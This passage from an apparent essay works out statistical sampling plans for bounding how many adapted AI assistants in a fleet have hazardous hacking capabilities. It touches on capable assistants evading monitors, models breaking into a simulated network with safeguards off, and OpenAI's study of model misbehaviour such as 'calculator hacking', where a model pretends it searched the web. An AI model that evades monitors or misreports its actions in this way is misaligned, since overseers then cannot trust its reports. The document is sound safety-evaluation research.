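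A strong prior could close the gap, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on the prior. In another of their examples, a tester who is willing to run the software for 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours has to roughly believe that figure before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini look for evidence that could justify such a belief and find each kind too weak. A development method that has succeeded in all of its first six projects has, on a uniform prior, a 7/8 chance of succeeding in the seventh. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They blame the "paucity of evidence" and don't expect better statistics to overcome it.

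Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, although later readers often took the earlier paper to set a numerical limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. By 2011, cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, but the main doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the mechanism that judges each result could be trusted. A developer of adapted instances should expect the same shift. A fleet is finite, unlike the future flying hours of an aircraft, so a company with enough money could test every instance. Its claim that none was hazardous would then depend entirely on every test result being correct and no instance changing afterwards.

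### What a bound on the number is still good for

The objection refutes any claim that a clean sample makes a fleet safe, but the bound is still useful, even for a harm that one instance could cause, because a hazardous instance also needs someone who uses it for that harm. Suppose one user in 10,000 would attempt a catastrophic attack if their assistant were capable of it, and that such users are no more likely than others to have a capable assistant. With 9,900 hazardous instances, the chance that at least one belongs to such a user is 63%. With 1,000 it is 9.5%, and with 100 it is 1%. Going from 300 clean tests to 30,000 therefore lowers the worst-case chance from 63% to 1%.

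The second assumption is doubtful. People who want to attack networks are likely to give their assistants notes and training data that make the assistants better at such attacks. If the 100 remaining instances belong mostly to these people, an attack is almost certain and the bound offers almost no protection. A share bound is therefore much more reassuring when the feared capability arises by accident, for example from fine-tuning on harmless documents, than when users develop it deliberately.

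A company can also use a bound to estimate how much its other safeguards have to handle. If a monitor stops 99% of attempted break-ins and each hazardous instance makes one attempt, 9,900 hazardous instances would get about 99 attempts through. With 100 hazardous instances, about one attempt would get through. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that no single component has to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody can claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, however good it is, so plants also need separate safety mechanisms.

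However, separate mechanisms don't necessarily fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Running the programs side by side improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the others. Similarly, an assistant that is unusually good at breaking into networks may also be unusually good at evading a monitor. The 99% should therefore come from trials against the most capable instances the company can find or build, since a figure measured on ordinary assistants could be far too high for these instances.

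## Choosing a sample size: the chance that an acceptable fleet passes

A company that can tolerate up to 1% of instances above the threshold might test 299 instances and approve the fleet if none exceeds it. This is a zero-failure plan, a rule fixed in advance that accepts the fleet only if all n tested instances stay below the threshold. The sample size of 299 is chosen only to stop bad fleets, without considering how often the plan will also stop good ones.

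### Accepting a bad fleet and rejecting a good one

A sampling plan can wrongly accept a fleet whose share is too high or wrongly reject one whose share is acceptable. Quality engineers call the chance of a wrong acceptance the consumer's risk, because the buyer ends up with the bad batch, and the chance of a wrong rejection the producer's risk. For a fleet of assistants that might break into networks, the public bears most of the consumer's risk.

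Both risks follow from the pass probability, the chance that a plan accepts a fleet whose true share above the threshold is p. If the plan allows up to c exceedances in n tests, the pass probability is P(X ≤ c), where X is the number of exceedances. The same binomial sum gives the Clopper–Pearson bound.

*Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, plots this probability against p. The plot is the plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve.

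For the 299-test plan, c is 0 and the sum reduces to (1 − p)^299. A fleet exactly at the 1% limit passes 4.95% of the time, as intended. But a fleet at half the limit passes only 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. So if the company was willing to accept 10,000 hazardous assistants out of its million and has only 1,000, it still has about a one in four chance of failing the test.

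To have a 95% chance of passing, the fleet needs a true share of

1 − 0.95^(1/299) = 0.017%

or about 172 instances in a million. That is some 58 times below the limit.

A larger sample makes this worse, because each extra test is another chance to fail. A company that keeps the zero-failure rule and wants a fleet at 0.1% to pass 95% of the time can run at most 51 tests, and 51 clean tests rule out only shares above 5.7%. Lowering the limit doesn't change the factor of 58 either. To pass 95% of the time, a fleet of a million can have at most about 17 hazardous instances with 2,995 tests and a limit of 0.1%, and at most one with 29,956 tests and a limit of 0.01%.

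A failed test is also hard to interpret. One exceedance in 299 tests is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.017% to 1.6%, so the company can't tell whether it has a serious problem or was just unlucky.

### Allowing three exceedances in 773 tests

A few-failure plan accepts the fleet if at most c of n tested instances exceed the threshold, where c is also fixed in advance. With c = 3, the company needs 773 tests to keep the consumer's risk at 5% for a limit of 1%. This plan uses the Clopper–Pearson calculation as a decision rule, since the fleet passes exactly when the upper bound on its share of instances above the threshold is at most 1%. Uddin and colleagues use the bound in the same way, and they send nothing to the simple model if no cutoff brings the bound under their limit.

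| True share | Pass probability, 299 tests, none allowed | Pass probability, 773 tests, three allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 86.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 99.2% |
| 0.2% | 55.0% | 92.9% |
| 0.3% | 40.7% | 79.6% |
| 0.5% | 22.3% | 46.0% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.013% |

The two plans are equally strict at the limit. Below it, the few-failure plan is much more likely to pass a fleet, which now has a 95% chance of passing at 0.177%, just over a sixth of the limit. In the last row, a fleet at twice the limit passes the zero-failure plan about once in 420 attempts, but passes the few-failure plan only about once in 7,600. The few-failure plan is better at stopping the worst fleets, even though it tolerates exceedances, because it tests more instances.

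This depends on the sample growing with c. NIST's worked example allows three defective parts in a sample of only 52, and a batch that is 12% defective still passes 11.5% of the time.

A fleet at half the limit fails even the 773-test plan more than half the time. Whether that matters depends on which fleets the company considers acceptable, which it has to decide before it can properly choose a plan.

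### Solving for n and c

The calculation needs two shares and two error rates. Let p₂ be the limit, and β the highest chance the company will accept of passing a fleet at that limit. Let p₁ be a share it considers clearly acceptable, and α the highest chance it will accept of failing a fleet at p₁. The plan has to meet two conditions:

P(X ≤ c) ≤ β when the true share is p₂

P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α when the true share is p₁

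NIST writes these as two equations and notes that they have no simple, direct solution. A search is easy, though. For each c, starting from 0, find the smallest n that meets the condition at p₂. Then check the condition at p₁, and stop at the first c that meets it. With p₂ = 1% and β = 5%, the search goes like this:

| Exceedances allowed, c | Tests, n | Pass probability at 0.1% | Share with a 95% pass probability |
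|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74.1% | 0.017% |
| 1 | 473 | 91.8% | 0.075% |
| 2 | 628 | 97.4% | 0.130% |
| 3 | 773 | 99.2% | 0.177% |

If a fleet with 0.1% of its instances above the threshold should pass at least 95% of the time, the search stops at 628 tests with two exceedances allowed. For a pass rate of at least 99%, the search stops at 773 tests with three allowed.

For small shares, c depends almost entirely on the ratio of p₂ to p₁. The ratio is 10 in the example above. If the company also wants a fleet at 0.5% to pass 95% of the time, the ratio is only 2, and the company needs about 3,140 tests with up to 22 exceedances allowed. I doubt many developers of hazardous systems would want to find 22 such instances and then approve the fleet.

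The error rates are conventional. According to *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025), ISO 2859-2, an international standard for inspecting single batches, limits the consumer's risk to about 10% and the producer's risk to 5%. With those rates and the same shares of 1% and 0.1%, the company would need 531 tests with two exceedances allowed, 97 fewer than if both risks were limited to 5%.

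The limit itself is harder to settle. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that a public authority should fix the acceptable failure probability before testing, as aviation regulators do, and finds that no major framework for AI risk states one. Separating this value judgment from the measurement seems right, because a developer that picks the limit after seeing the results can always pass. The proposal covers only p₂. The developer can reasonably choose p₁, since a wrong rejection mostly harms the developer.

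To choose p₁, the developer needs a rough idea of its fleet's true share. McGrath and Burke face the same difficulty when planning estimates, and suggest that a planner may at least know from experience whether a share is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The bound still holds if the guess is wrong, but the fleet will be more likely to fail than the developer expected, or the sample will be larger than necessary.

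### The dispute over accepting known exceedances

Many people find it unacceptable to approve a fleet after finding three assistants that can break into networks. *Zero acceptance number quick switching system for compliance sampling* says that safety inspections invariably use zero-failure plans, which reject a batch if the sample contains any failures, but it also says these plans are poor at separating good batches from bad ones.

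*Zero acceptance number quick switching system* (2010) proposes a remedy that keeps the zero-failure requirement but gives a rejected batch another chance under set rules. Chirico (2018) reports that a new aerospace standard, AS9138, adopted zero-failure plans with the stated aim of prioritizing the consumer's risk over the producer's.

SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* disputes that aim, pointing out that a zero-failure plan protects the consumer no better than a plan with the same limit that allows exceedances. It also says that zero-failure plans are popular with car and drug companies that fear lawsuits, because the plans leave no evidence that a company knowingly passed a defective item. A developer with the same fear would have a reason to test few instances.

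The company can approve the fleet and still repair the three assistants. It can wipe each one's memory or retrain its adapter, then test it again. But it must count all three when it calculates the bound for the rest of the fleet, rather than report a clean sample after the repairs, because they are its evidence about the instances it didn't test.

The results for 773 accounts are evidence about the others only because p is unknown. If the company knew that each account had an independent 0.1% chance of being hazardous, it would learn nothing about the others from these results. Since it doesn't know this, three exceedances make a higher share more plausible across all the accounts.

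Bernburg and Klauenberg show that when testing uses up the items, as germinating seeds does, a bound for the whole batch can mislead about the items that remain. In their most extreme example, 50 items from a batch of 90 are tested under the ISO plan and none is defective. The limit is 2%, so even one defective item among the remaining 40 would exceed it. Under a uniform prior, the chance of at least one is 44%. This hardly matters for a fleet of a million, and the company tests copies anyway. It would matter for a provider with 90 tenants that wanted to vouch for the 40 it hadn't tested.

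Repairing only the instances found above the threshold would leave many others in use. With three exceedances in 773 tests, the lower bound on the share above the threshold is about 0.106%, so in a fleet of a million, repairing those three would leave roughly a thousand or more. If the three have something in common, such as the same software tool, it may be possible to find and repair many of the others too, but showing that the repair had worked would then require a new sample.

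The 1% limit allows nearly 10,000 hazardous assistants, so it is too high for anyone who finds 1,000 intolerable. If the company kept that limit but required a sample of 299 with no exceedances, a fleet with 1,000 hazardous assistants would still have a 74% chance of passing, and the company would then find none of them to repair. For a severe hazard, the company should lower the limit and investigate every exceedance, whether or not the fleet passes.

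### What the tests cost

A real price gives some idea of the budget. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models try to take over a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. If each instance in a sample took one such run, the bill would be:

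| Plan | Limit | Cost at $168 a run | Cost at $429 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 tests, none allowed | 1% | $50,000 | $128,000 |
| 773 tests, three allowed | 1% | $130,000 | $332,000 |
| 2,995 tests, none allowed | 0.1% | $503,000 | $1.3 million |
| 29,956 tests, none allowed | 0.01% | $5.0 million | $12.9 million |

These figures are rough, partly because a budget depends on the mean cost, which a few very long runs can push well above the median. The prices are also for successful runs, but most instances in an acceptable fleet would fail, and a failing agent may keep spending until it reaches its time or money limit. At $168 per task, testing each instance on fifty tasks would bring even the 299-test plan to $2.5 million, although most break-in tasks probably cost less than breaking into an entire hardened network. If the base model can pass the test, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in all 12 runs,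 there is little point in sampling its fleet to show that few instances can.

The 773-test plan costs about $80,000 more than the 299-test plan at the lower price. For a fleet with a true share of 0.1%, the larger plan cuts the chance of a wrong rejection from 26% to 0.8%. It is therefore worth the extra money if a wrong rejection costs the company more than about $318,000, for example by delaying a launch or forcing the company to switch off a memory feature for everyone.

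The gap is much larger if the company responds to a rejection by testing every instance and repairing all the hazardous ones. NIST gives the average number of tests under this policy as

n + (1 − pass probability) · (N − n)

For a million instances and a true share of 0.1%, that is about 259,000 tests ($43 million) with the zero-failure plan and 8,800 ($1.5 million) with the few-failure plan. Minitab's *How do I create an accept on none (C=0) acceptance sampling plan?* similarly warns that a zero-failure plan saves inspections when quality is very good, but will probably require more in total when quality isn't close to perfect.

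The extra $42 million buys some safety. If every rejected fleet is fully tested and repaired, the average share of instances left above the threshold, over many fleets with the same starting share, is at most 0.12% under the zero-failure plan and at most 0.25% under the few-failure plan. But a company willing to spend that much could gain more safety by lowering its limit. A few-failure plan for a limit of 0.1% allows three exceedances in about 7,750 tests, which cost $1.3 million at $168 per test.

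## Several thresholds, interim looks and repeated rounds

The plans so far involve one capability, one sample and one decision, but a real testing programme usually has several of each. The company might test its instances for help with biological weapons as well as hacking, check the results as they come in, and repeat the tests every month. Each extra threshold, look or round is another chance to get a clean sample by luck, and a 5% risk of error applies to only one such chance.

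### One sample, several thresholds

Suppose the company tests 299 instances for five hazardous capabilities, each with its own threshold and its own share p, and all five shares are exactly 1%. For each capability, there is a 5% chance that no tested instance exceeds its threshold. If the five results are independent, there is a 22% chance that this happens for at least one capability. The company would then report an upper bound of 0.997% for a capability whose true share is 1%.

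The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of thresholds M. The risks for the separate bounds then add up to at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05/M

p ≈ ln(M/0.05)/n

| Thresholds, M | Numerator | Clean tests for 1% | Clean tests for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 3 | 4.09 | 408 | 4,093 |
| 5 | 4.61 | 459 | 4,603 |
| 10 | 5.30 | 528 | 5,296 |
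| 100 | 7.60 | 757 | 7,598 |

The number of instances needed grows slowly, by about 69 for each doubling of M at a limit of 1%. The total number of tests grows much faster, because every instance has to take all M tests. The correction holds even if the capabilities are related, for example if instances that are good at hacking also tend to be good at acting autonomously. Knowing that the five capabilities were independent would reduce the number of instances only from 459 to 457.

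The company doesn't need the correction if it approves the fleet only when all five capabilities pass their tests. If 1% of the fleet's instances are above the hacking threshold, the fleet passes the hacking test at most 5% of the time, so it is approved at most 5% of the time, whatever the other four tests show. But this rule rejects many good fleets. If the share above each threshold is 0.1% and the five capabilities are independent, the fleet passes all five 299-instance tests only 22% of the time. Testing 773 instances and allowing three exceedances per capability raises this to 96%. The correction matters when the company wants to vouch for the capabilities that passed even though others failed.

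In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for species and genetic mutations. They want an upper bound on the prevalence of the most common species that a survey has missed. They start from the bound ln(M/0.05)/n and warn that replacing M with K, the number of species that didn't appear, breaks the guarantee because which species are counted in K depends on the data.

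Colombi and colleagues' first refinement allows for the worst possible set of prevalences. For five thresholds and 459 instances, it changes the bound by less than one part in 10,000. The second replaces M with an estimate that shrinks as more species are observed, plus a margin for error. It helps when a survey covers many species and most are common. For five thresholds with no exceedances, the margin outweighs the gain, so the bound is about 1.1% instead of 1.0%. They also prove that no bound valid for every set of prevalences can be of a smaller order than ln(K/0.05)/n. A company with a few thresholds can therefore use the simple rule.

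The rule fails if the number of hazard types, M, has no limit. Colombi and colleagues prove that in this case no useful bound can depend on the sample size and confidence level alone. A valid bound also has to use the data, specifically the average number of species per sampled site, and it shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/n. A company that searches its instances for "anything alarming" therefore has to set a maximum number of hazard types in advance or accept a weaker bound.

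### OpenAI's search for new kinds of misbehaviour

Researchers at OpenAI faced this choice and set a maximum. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. They compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in real traffic after release, analysing about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

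OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2.

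They registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the simulation would beat the assumption that rates stay the same as under the previous model, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The second was that the simulation would beat estimates from prompts chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The p-value was 0.135 with the original forecasts, 0.006 after they improved the simulation, and 0.047 after they corrected an error in the rival estimates. They made that correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the last result as confirmation. A team without a public registration could have reported only the p-value it preferred.

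The third hypothesis, H3, was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. To test it, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations from after the release of GPT-5.4. They assumed that the audit would catch any new type that appeared at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 new types. Dividing the 5% error among 10 types leaves 0.5% for each, so the threshold is the rate at which

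P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000) = 0.005

Under the Poisson approximation, this happens when the expected number of occurrences is 20.0, so the threshold is 20.0/700,000, or 0.00286% (about one in 35,000).

Most of that figure comes from assuming that the audit needs 10 occurrences to reveal a new type. If there were only one possible new type and a single occurrence were enough to reveal it, the threshold would be 3.0/700,000, or 0.0004%. Allowing for 10 types raises it to 0.0008%, and also requiring 10 occurrences raises it to 0.0029%.

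The audit found no new type, so H3 holds at 95% confidence if both assumptions are right. There is little evidence that the audit catches everything that occurs 10 times. The researchers showed that their method would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but they call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

The unit in H3 is the final answer in a conversation, not an adapted instance, so 0.00286% is not a bound on p. If users were equally active and 1% of instances showed a new misbehaviour in one out of 1,000 answers, it would appear in only 0.001% of all answers, well below the threshold.

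OpenAI acknowledges that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 700,000 answers would contain 3.5 cases on average, far fewer than the audit needs. Smaller simulations can only rule out higher rates. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, and the H3 calculation for a sample of 54,000 would give a threshold of about 0.037%.

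### Looking at the results early

A company that plans 299 tests will probably look at the results as they arrive. This is harmless if the company accepts the fleet only when all 299 tests are clean. A sample that is clean at the end was also clean at every earlier look, so looking early creates no new way to pass.

The company may even stop early and report an upper bound of 3/n after n clean tests. If the true share is 1%, that bound is too low only when the first 300 or so tests are all clean, which happens about 5% of the time, no matter how often anyone checks the results.

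A betting game shows why. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each test being clean, at odds that are fair if p is 1%. Each clean test multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and the first exceedance loses all of it. After 299 clean tests, the gambler has just over $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization* (2026) uses this kind of all-or-nothing bet in a proof about tests that can stop at any time.

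Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* checked the rule by simulation. An inspector tested products until the first defect, then calculated 3/n from the n good products before it. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of three defect rates, the bound held about 95% of the time. When the inspector stopped halfway to the first defect, the bound held more than 99.7% of the time.

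Extending the sample after an exceedance is different, because it gives a failed fleet a second chance. Suppose the company starts with the zero-failure plan of 299 tests but, if it finds exactly one exceedance, switches to the plan that allows one in 473. At a true share of 1%, the chance of acceptance is

0.0495 + 0.1496 · 0.1740 = 7.6%

The first term is the chance of no exceedances in 299 tests. The second is the chance of exactly one exceedance in 299 tests, multiplied by the chance of none in the next 174. Each plan has a 5% risk on its own, but the company has used both. If it is also willing to continue to 628 tests, allowing two exceedances, and then to 773, allowing three, the risk reaches 10.7%.

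With no limit on extensions, a fleet at exactly 1% will eventually pass. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes the general problem that ordinary confidence intervals will eventually contradict one another if a tester recalculates them after every observation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the everyday example of a team that watches a reliability dashboard and stops when it first looks good.

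### Plans that allow a second chance

A company can extend the sample if it plans the extension in advance and splits the 5% risk between the two chances to accept. For a limit of 1%, it could accept after 368 tests with no exceedances. If there is exactly one, it continues to 497 tests and accepts if there are no more. The total risk is 4.99%. A fleet with a true share of 0.1% passes 91.6% of the time, almost as often as under the fixed plan of 473 tests with one exceedance allowed, and needs about 400 tests on average.

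The 5% error allowance has to be divided among the looks before testing starts. A company that sets its first look at 299 tests uses nearly all of the allowance on that look. To let a fleet with one exceedance pass at a second look without breaking the guarantee, the company would have to continue to 874 tests.

With a confidence sequence, the tester doesn't need to plan the looks in advance. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true share. Because this probability covers all the intervals at once, the tester can stop at any time and for any reason, including a favorable latest bound. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to benchmark scores, so that an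 evaluator can stop once an estimate is accurate enough.

The choice of formula matters enormously for rare capabilities. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence that adds this margin to the observed share:

√(ln(2 · log₂(2n)/0.05) / (2n))

After 1,000 clean tests, the margin is 5.5%, while the ordinary upper bound is 0.3%. Ruling out a share above 1% would take about 32,300 clean tests. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the formula loses the main advantage of a clean sample, which is that the ordinary bound shrinks roughly as 1/n.

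Splitting the gambler's dollar between two bets gives a better rule. The all-or-nothing bet loses everything at the first exceedance, so the gambler puts only 50 cents on it and the other 50 cents on a bet that can survive exceedances. The second bet multiplies its stake by 0.998/0.99 after each clean test and by 0.2 after each exceedance. These odds are also fair if p is 1%, and they favour the gambler if p is 0.2%. The company accepts the fleet as soon as the two stakes together reach $20.

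| Exceedances so far | Tests in a plan fixed in advance | Tests under the betting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 326 |
| 1 | 473 | 660 |
| 2 | 628 | 861 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,062 |

To use the middle column, the company has to choose one row before it starts testing. Under the betting rule, it can accept at whichever row it reaches first, and the total risk is still at most 5%. For a clean sample, the betting rule needs only 27 extra tests. The second bet is a version of Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, which Chang recommends for deciding between two specified probabilities. Applying the betting rule to every possible share, not only 1%, produces a full confidence sequence.

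*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses similar bets to decide when a developer has tested an AI agent enough. It bounds the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. In simulations based on 4,961 real coding sessions with 538 kinds of failure, the bound held at every look up to 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of runs. The bound took 3,045 sessions on average to fall below 10%, partly because the true chance started at about 15% and fell slowly.

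They target the combined probability of all unseen failures, while Colombi and colleagues bound only the probability of the most common one. If 1,000 unseen kinds of failure each occurred in 0.01% of sessions, and never together, the combined probability would be 10%, but the largest individual probability would be only 0.01%. Colombi and colleagues also turn their bounds into stopping rules. Their theorems assume a fixed n, so the support for stopping early with data-dependent bounds comes from simulations, in which the rules stopped too soon in at most 0.5% of runs.

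### Drawing again until the sample is clean

A company that dislikes its result can also discard the sample and draw a new one. If the true share is 1%, each new sample of 299 has a 5% chance of containing no instances above the threshold. The chance of getting at least one such sample in five tries is 22%, by the same calculation as for five thresholds.

Redrawing takes fewer tests than one might expect, because the company can abandon each sample at the first exceedance. If the true share is 1%, the company would run about 1,900 tests on average before it had a clean sample, and would find about 19 hazardous instances in the process. If it reported only the last 299 tests, readers could not tell its report from an honest one.

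The company should instead count every instance it has tested. Suppose the first 299 tests yield four exceedances and the next 299 yield none. The second sample alone gives an upper bound of 1.0%, but the combined four exceedances in 598 tests give about 1.5%. Outsiders can't make this correction unless they know about the first sample, which is a good reason to require developers to register each sample before testing it.

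A company may legitimately draw a new sample if it has repaired the fleet since the last test, because the old results came from instances that no longer exist. But if the repairs have no effect, a company that retrains some adapters after every failed test has the same 22% chance of passing within five tries as one that simply redraws the sample. Cycles of testing and repair therefore need an error budget too.

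If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the budget can shrink from one to the next. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) divides its error over an unlimited series of looks in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of the look. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so round k gets

0.05 · 6/(π²k²)

The first round gets 3.0% and the second 0.76%. Ruling out a share of 1% then takes 348 clean tests in the first round, 486 in the second and 843 in the twelfth. A company that has failed several times must provide stronger evidence on its next attempt, which seems right.

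In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply such a budget to programs that improve themselves. In each round, the program proposes edited versions of itself, and a test decides whether one of them is good enough to replace it. If the rounds' error levels add up to at most 5%, the chance of any wrong decision in the series is at most 5%. In six recorded series in which a small language model rewrote its own instructions, their method decided every round correctly after reading 19.4% of the scores on average.

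### Twelve monthly bounds

Routine testing raises the same problem even when no one is trying to game the result. If the company publishes a 95% bound every month, each bound can have a 5% chance of being too low. With independent samples, the chance that all twelve bounds in a year hold may be as low as 54%.

Whether this calls for a correction depends on the decision. If each bound only determines whether that month's fleet stays in use, and a mistake would do limited harm before the next test, 95% confidence for each month is reasonable. If a single wrong approval could be disastrous, the company should limit the risk for the year as a whole. For a limit of 1%, dividing the 5% risk of error equally among twelve rounds raises the number of clean tests needed from 299 to 546 a month, or from 3,588 to 6,552 a year.

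As with several capabilities, the company needs no correction to claim that the share stayed below 1% at all twelve tests, if it makes the claim only when all twelve samples are clean. But a fleet with a steady share of 0.1% would produce twelve clean samples in only 2.8% of years.

Combining the twelve samples would give 3,588 clean tests and an upper bound of 0.083%, but this bound would apply to the current fleet only if its instances had not changed since the first round. Otherwise, the older results deserve less weight. Confidence sequences have the same limitation. Li and colleagues point out that if the probability could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, past results would contain no information about the next one. Their method works because the chance of an unseen failure can only fall as testing reveals more kinds of failure, whereas the share of hazardous instances in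 a fleet can also rise.

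## Assumptions that can make the bound wrong

A company that tests 3,000 instances and finds none above the threshold can report that at most 0.1% of its fleet is above it. That is correct only if the company drew the instances at random from the whole fleet, no test missed an instance above the threshold, and the fleet hasn't changed since. Readers can't tell from the published percentage whether these conditions hold. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies 3/n to conventional software and similarly assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each kind of input will occur in use.

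### Instances missing from the sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list of instances from which the company can actually draw. Some users opt out of testing, some assistants run only on the user's own device, and some business contracts forbid copying a customer's instance. Suppose these cases make up 2% of the fleet, or 20,000 of one million. The 3,000 clean tests then bound the share among the other 980,000 at 0.1%, but all 20,000 missing instances could be hazardous. The bound for the whole fleet is

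0.98 · 0.0998% + 2% = 2.10%

Testing more instances from the same list would barely lower the bound, since even 30,000 clean tests would leave it at 2.01%. The missing instances may also be more likely than average to exceed the threshold, because someone training an assistant to break into networks has a good reason to opt out.

The simplest honest repair is to publish the 0.1% as a bound for the 980,000 instances and state that nobody tested the other 20,000. A better one is to reach some of them, for example by having business customers run the test on their own premises. Suppose the company manages to test a random 368 of the 20,000 and all are clean. If it splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two groups, the bound is 0.997% for the group that was missing and 0.123% for the rest, which gives

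0.02 · 0.997% + 0.98 · 0.123% = 0.14%

The 368 have to be a random draw, though. Volunteers would again leave out the people with something to hide.

Instances can also drop out during testing because an adapter doesn't load or a large memory makes the copy time out. Aharon and colleagues lost 18 of their 80 public adapters this way. If the company replaces each failed copy with another draw, it excludes such instances from the sampling frame. It should count failed copies as exceedances. Five failures among 3,000 draws would then raise the bound from 0.10% to 0.35%, so the company would have a strong incentive to fix the copying software.

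### Unequal chances and uneven adaptation

If a hazardous instance is only a quarter as likely to enter the sample as any other, the bound from 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. This could happen if the company tests only at night, when the hobbyists keep their assistants busy. The tester can correct for unequal chances of selection if they are known. Li and colleagues extend their bound on unseen failures to tests that favour some tasks over others, but only where the tester knows how the test differs from deployment.

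Equal chances don't solve everything either. Suppose most users barely change their assistants, and the risk lies with the most heavily adapted 1%. A random sample of 300 contains about three of these instances. If all three are clean, the upper bound for that group is

1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%

The 1% bound for the whole fleet is still correct, but it would hold even if nearly all of the 10,000 heavily adapted instances were hazardous. A reader who took it to mean that any given instance has at most a 1% chance of being hazardous could be badly wrong about the heavily adapted ones.

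The company can fix this by sampling the heavily adapted group separately. If it tests 299 of those 10,000 instances and finds none above the threshold, the bound for the group falls to 1%, or about 100 instances. The company has to define the group before it sees any results, using something it can measure without running the test, such as the size of an instance's memory or weight change.

A company can also run fewer tests when some instances have hardly changed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that if a proof rules out failures everywhere except in a region with weight w, sampling only inside that region cuts the number of tests by a factor of 1/w. Suppose 90% of the assistants have no memory and unchanged weights, so the base model's clean result covers them. To bound the whole fleet at 0.1%, the company only has to bound the remaining 10% at 1%, which takes 299 clean tests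 rather than 2,995.

### Users who pick the strongest instance

A random sample shows what a randomly chosen instance can do, but people don't always choose at random. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) analyses this problem in chemistry and materials science, where a predictive model scores many candidate designs and researchers make only the one with the highest score. Suppose a random audit finds that the model badly overrates a fraction p of candidates. Overrated candidates tend to get the highest scores, so the chance that the top scorer among m candidates is badly overrated can be roughly m times p, up to a maximum of 1.

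The same arithmetic applies to a fleet if users can trade adapters, or if a service sends each hard job to the assistant with the best record. With p = 0.1%, a fleet of 1,000 assistants has a 63% chance of containing at least one hazardous instance, so someone who wants an assistant that is good at hacking and can compare all 1,000 will probably find one.

Ma and Zhao recommend that the auditor repeat the selection as it happens in use and check only the winners, instead of auditing the whole distribution. A company that tests assistants at random would need about 300,000 clean tests, enough to bound p at about 0.001%, to show that the winner of a 1,000-assistant pool is hazardous less than 1% of the time. It could show the same thing by repeating the selection 299 times and finding no hazardous winner. Ma and Zhao prove that no audit can give this guarantee with far fewer checks.

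They also tried the method on three design tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate. With 120 rounds of selection, the audit's results had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well the search performed. For R², the usual measure of a model's accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.33 in one setting.

The saving depends on being able to select assistants with little testing. If finding the best hacker among 1,000 assistants means running the full test on each, 299 rounds would require 299,000 tests and save nothing. The method suits a fleet whose users choose assistants by ratings or past results. If each user is stuck with one assistant, there is no selection to imitate, and the random sample is the right audit.

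### Shared adapters

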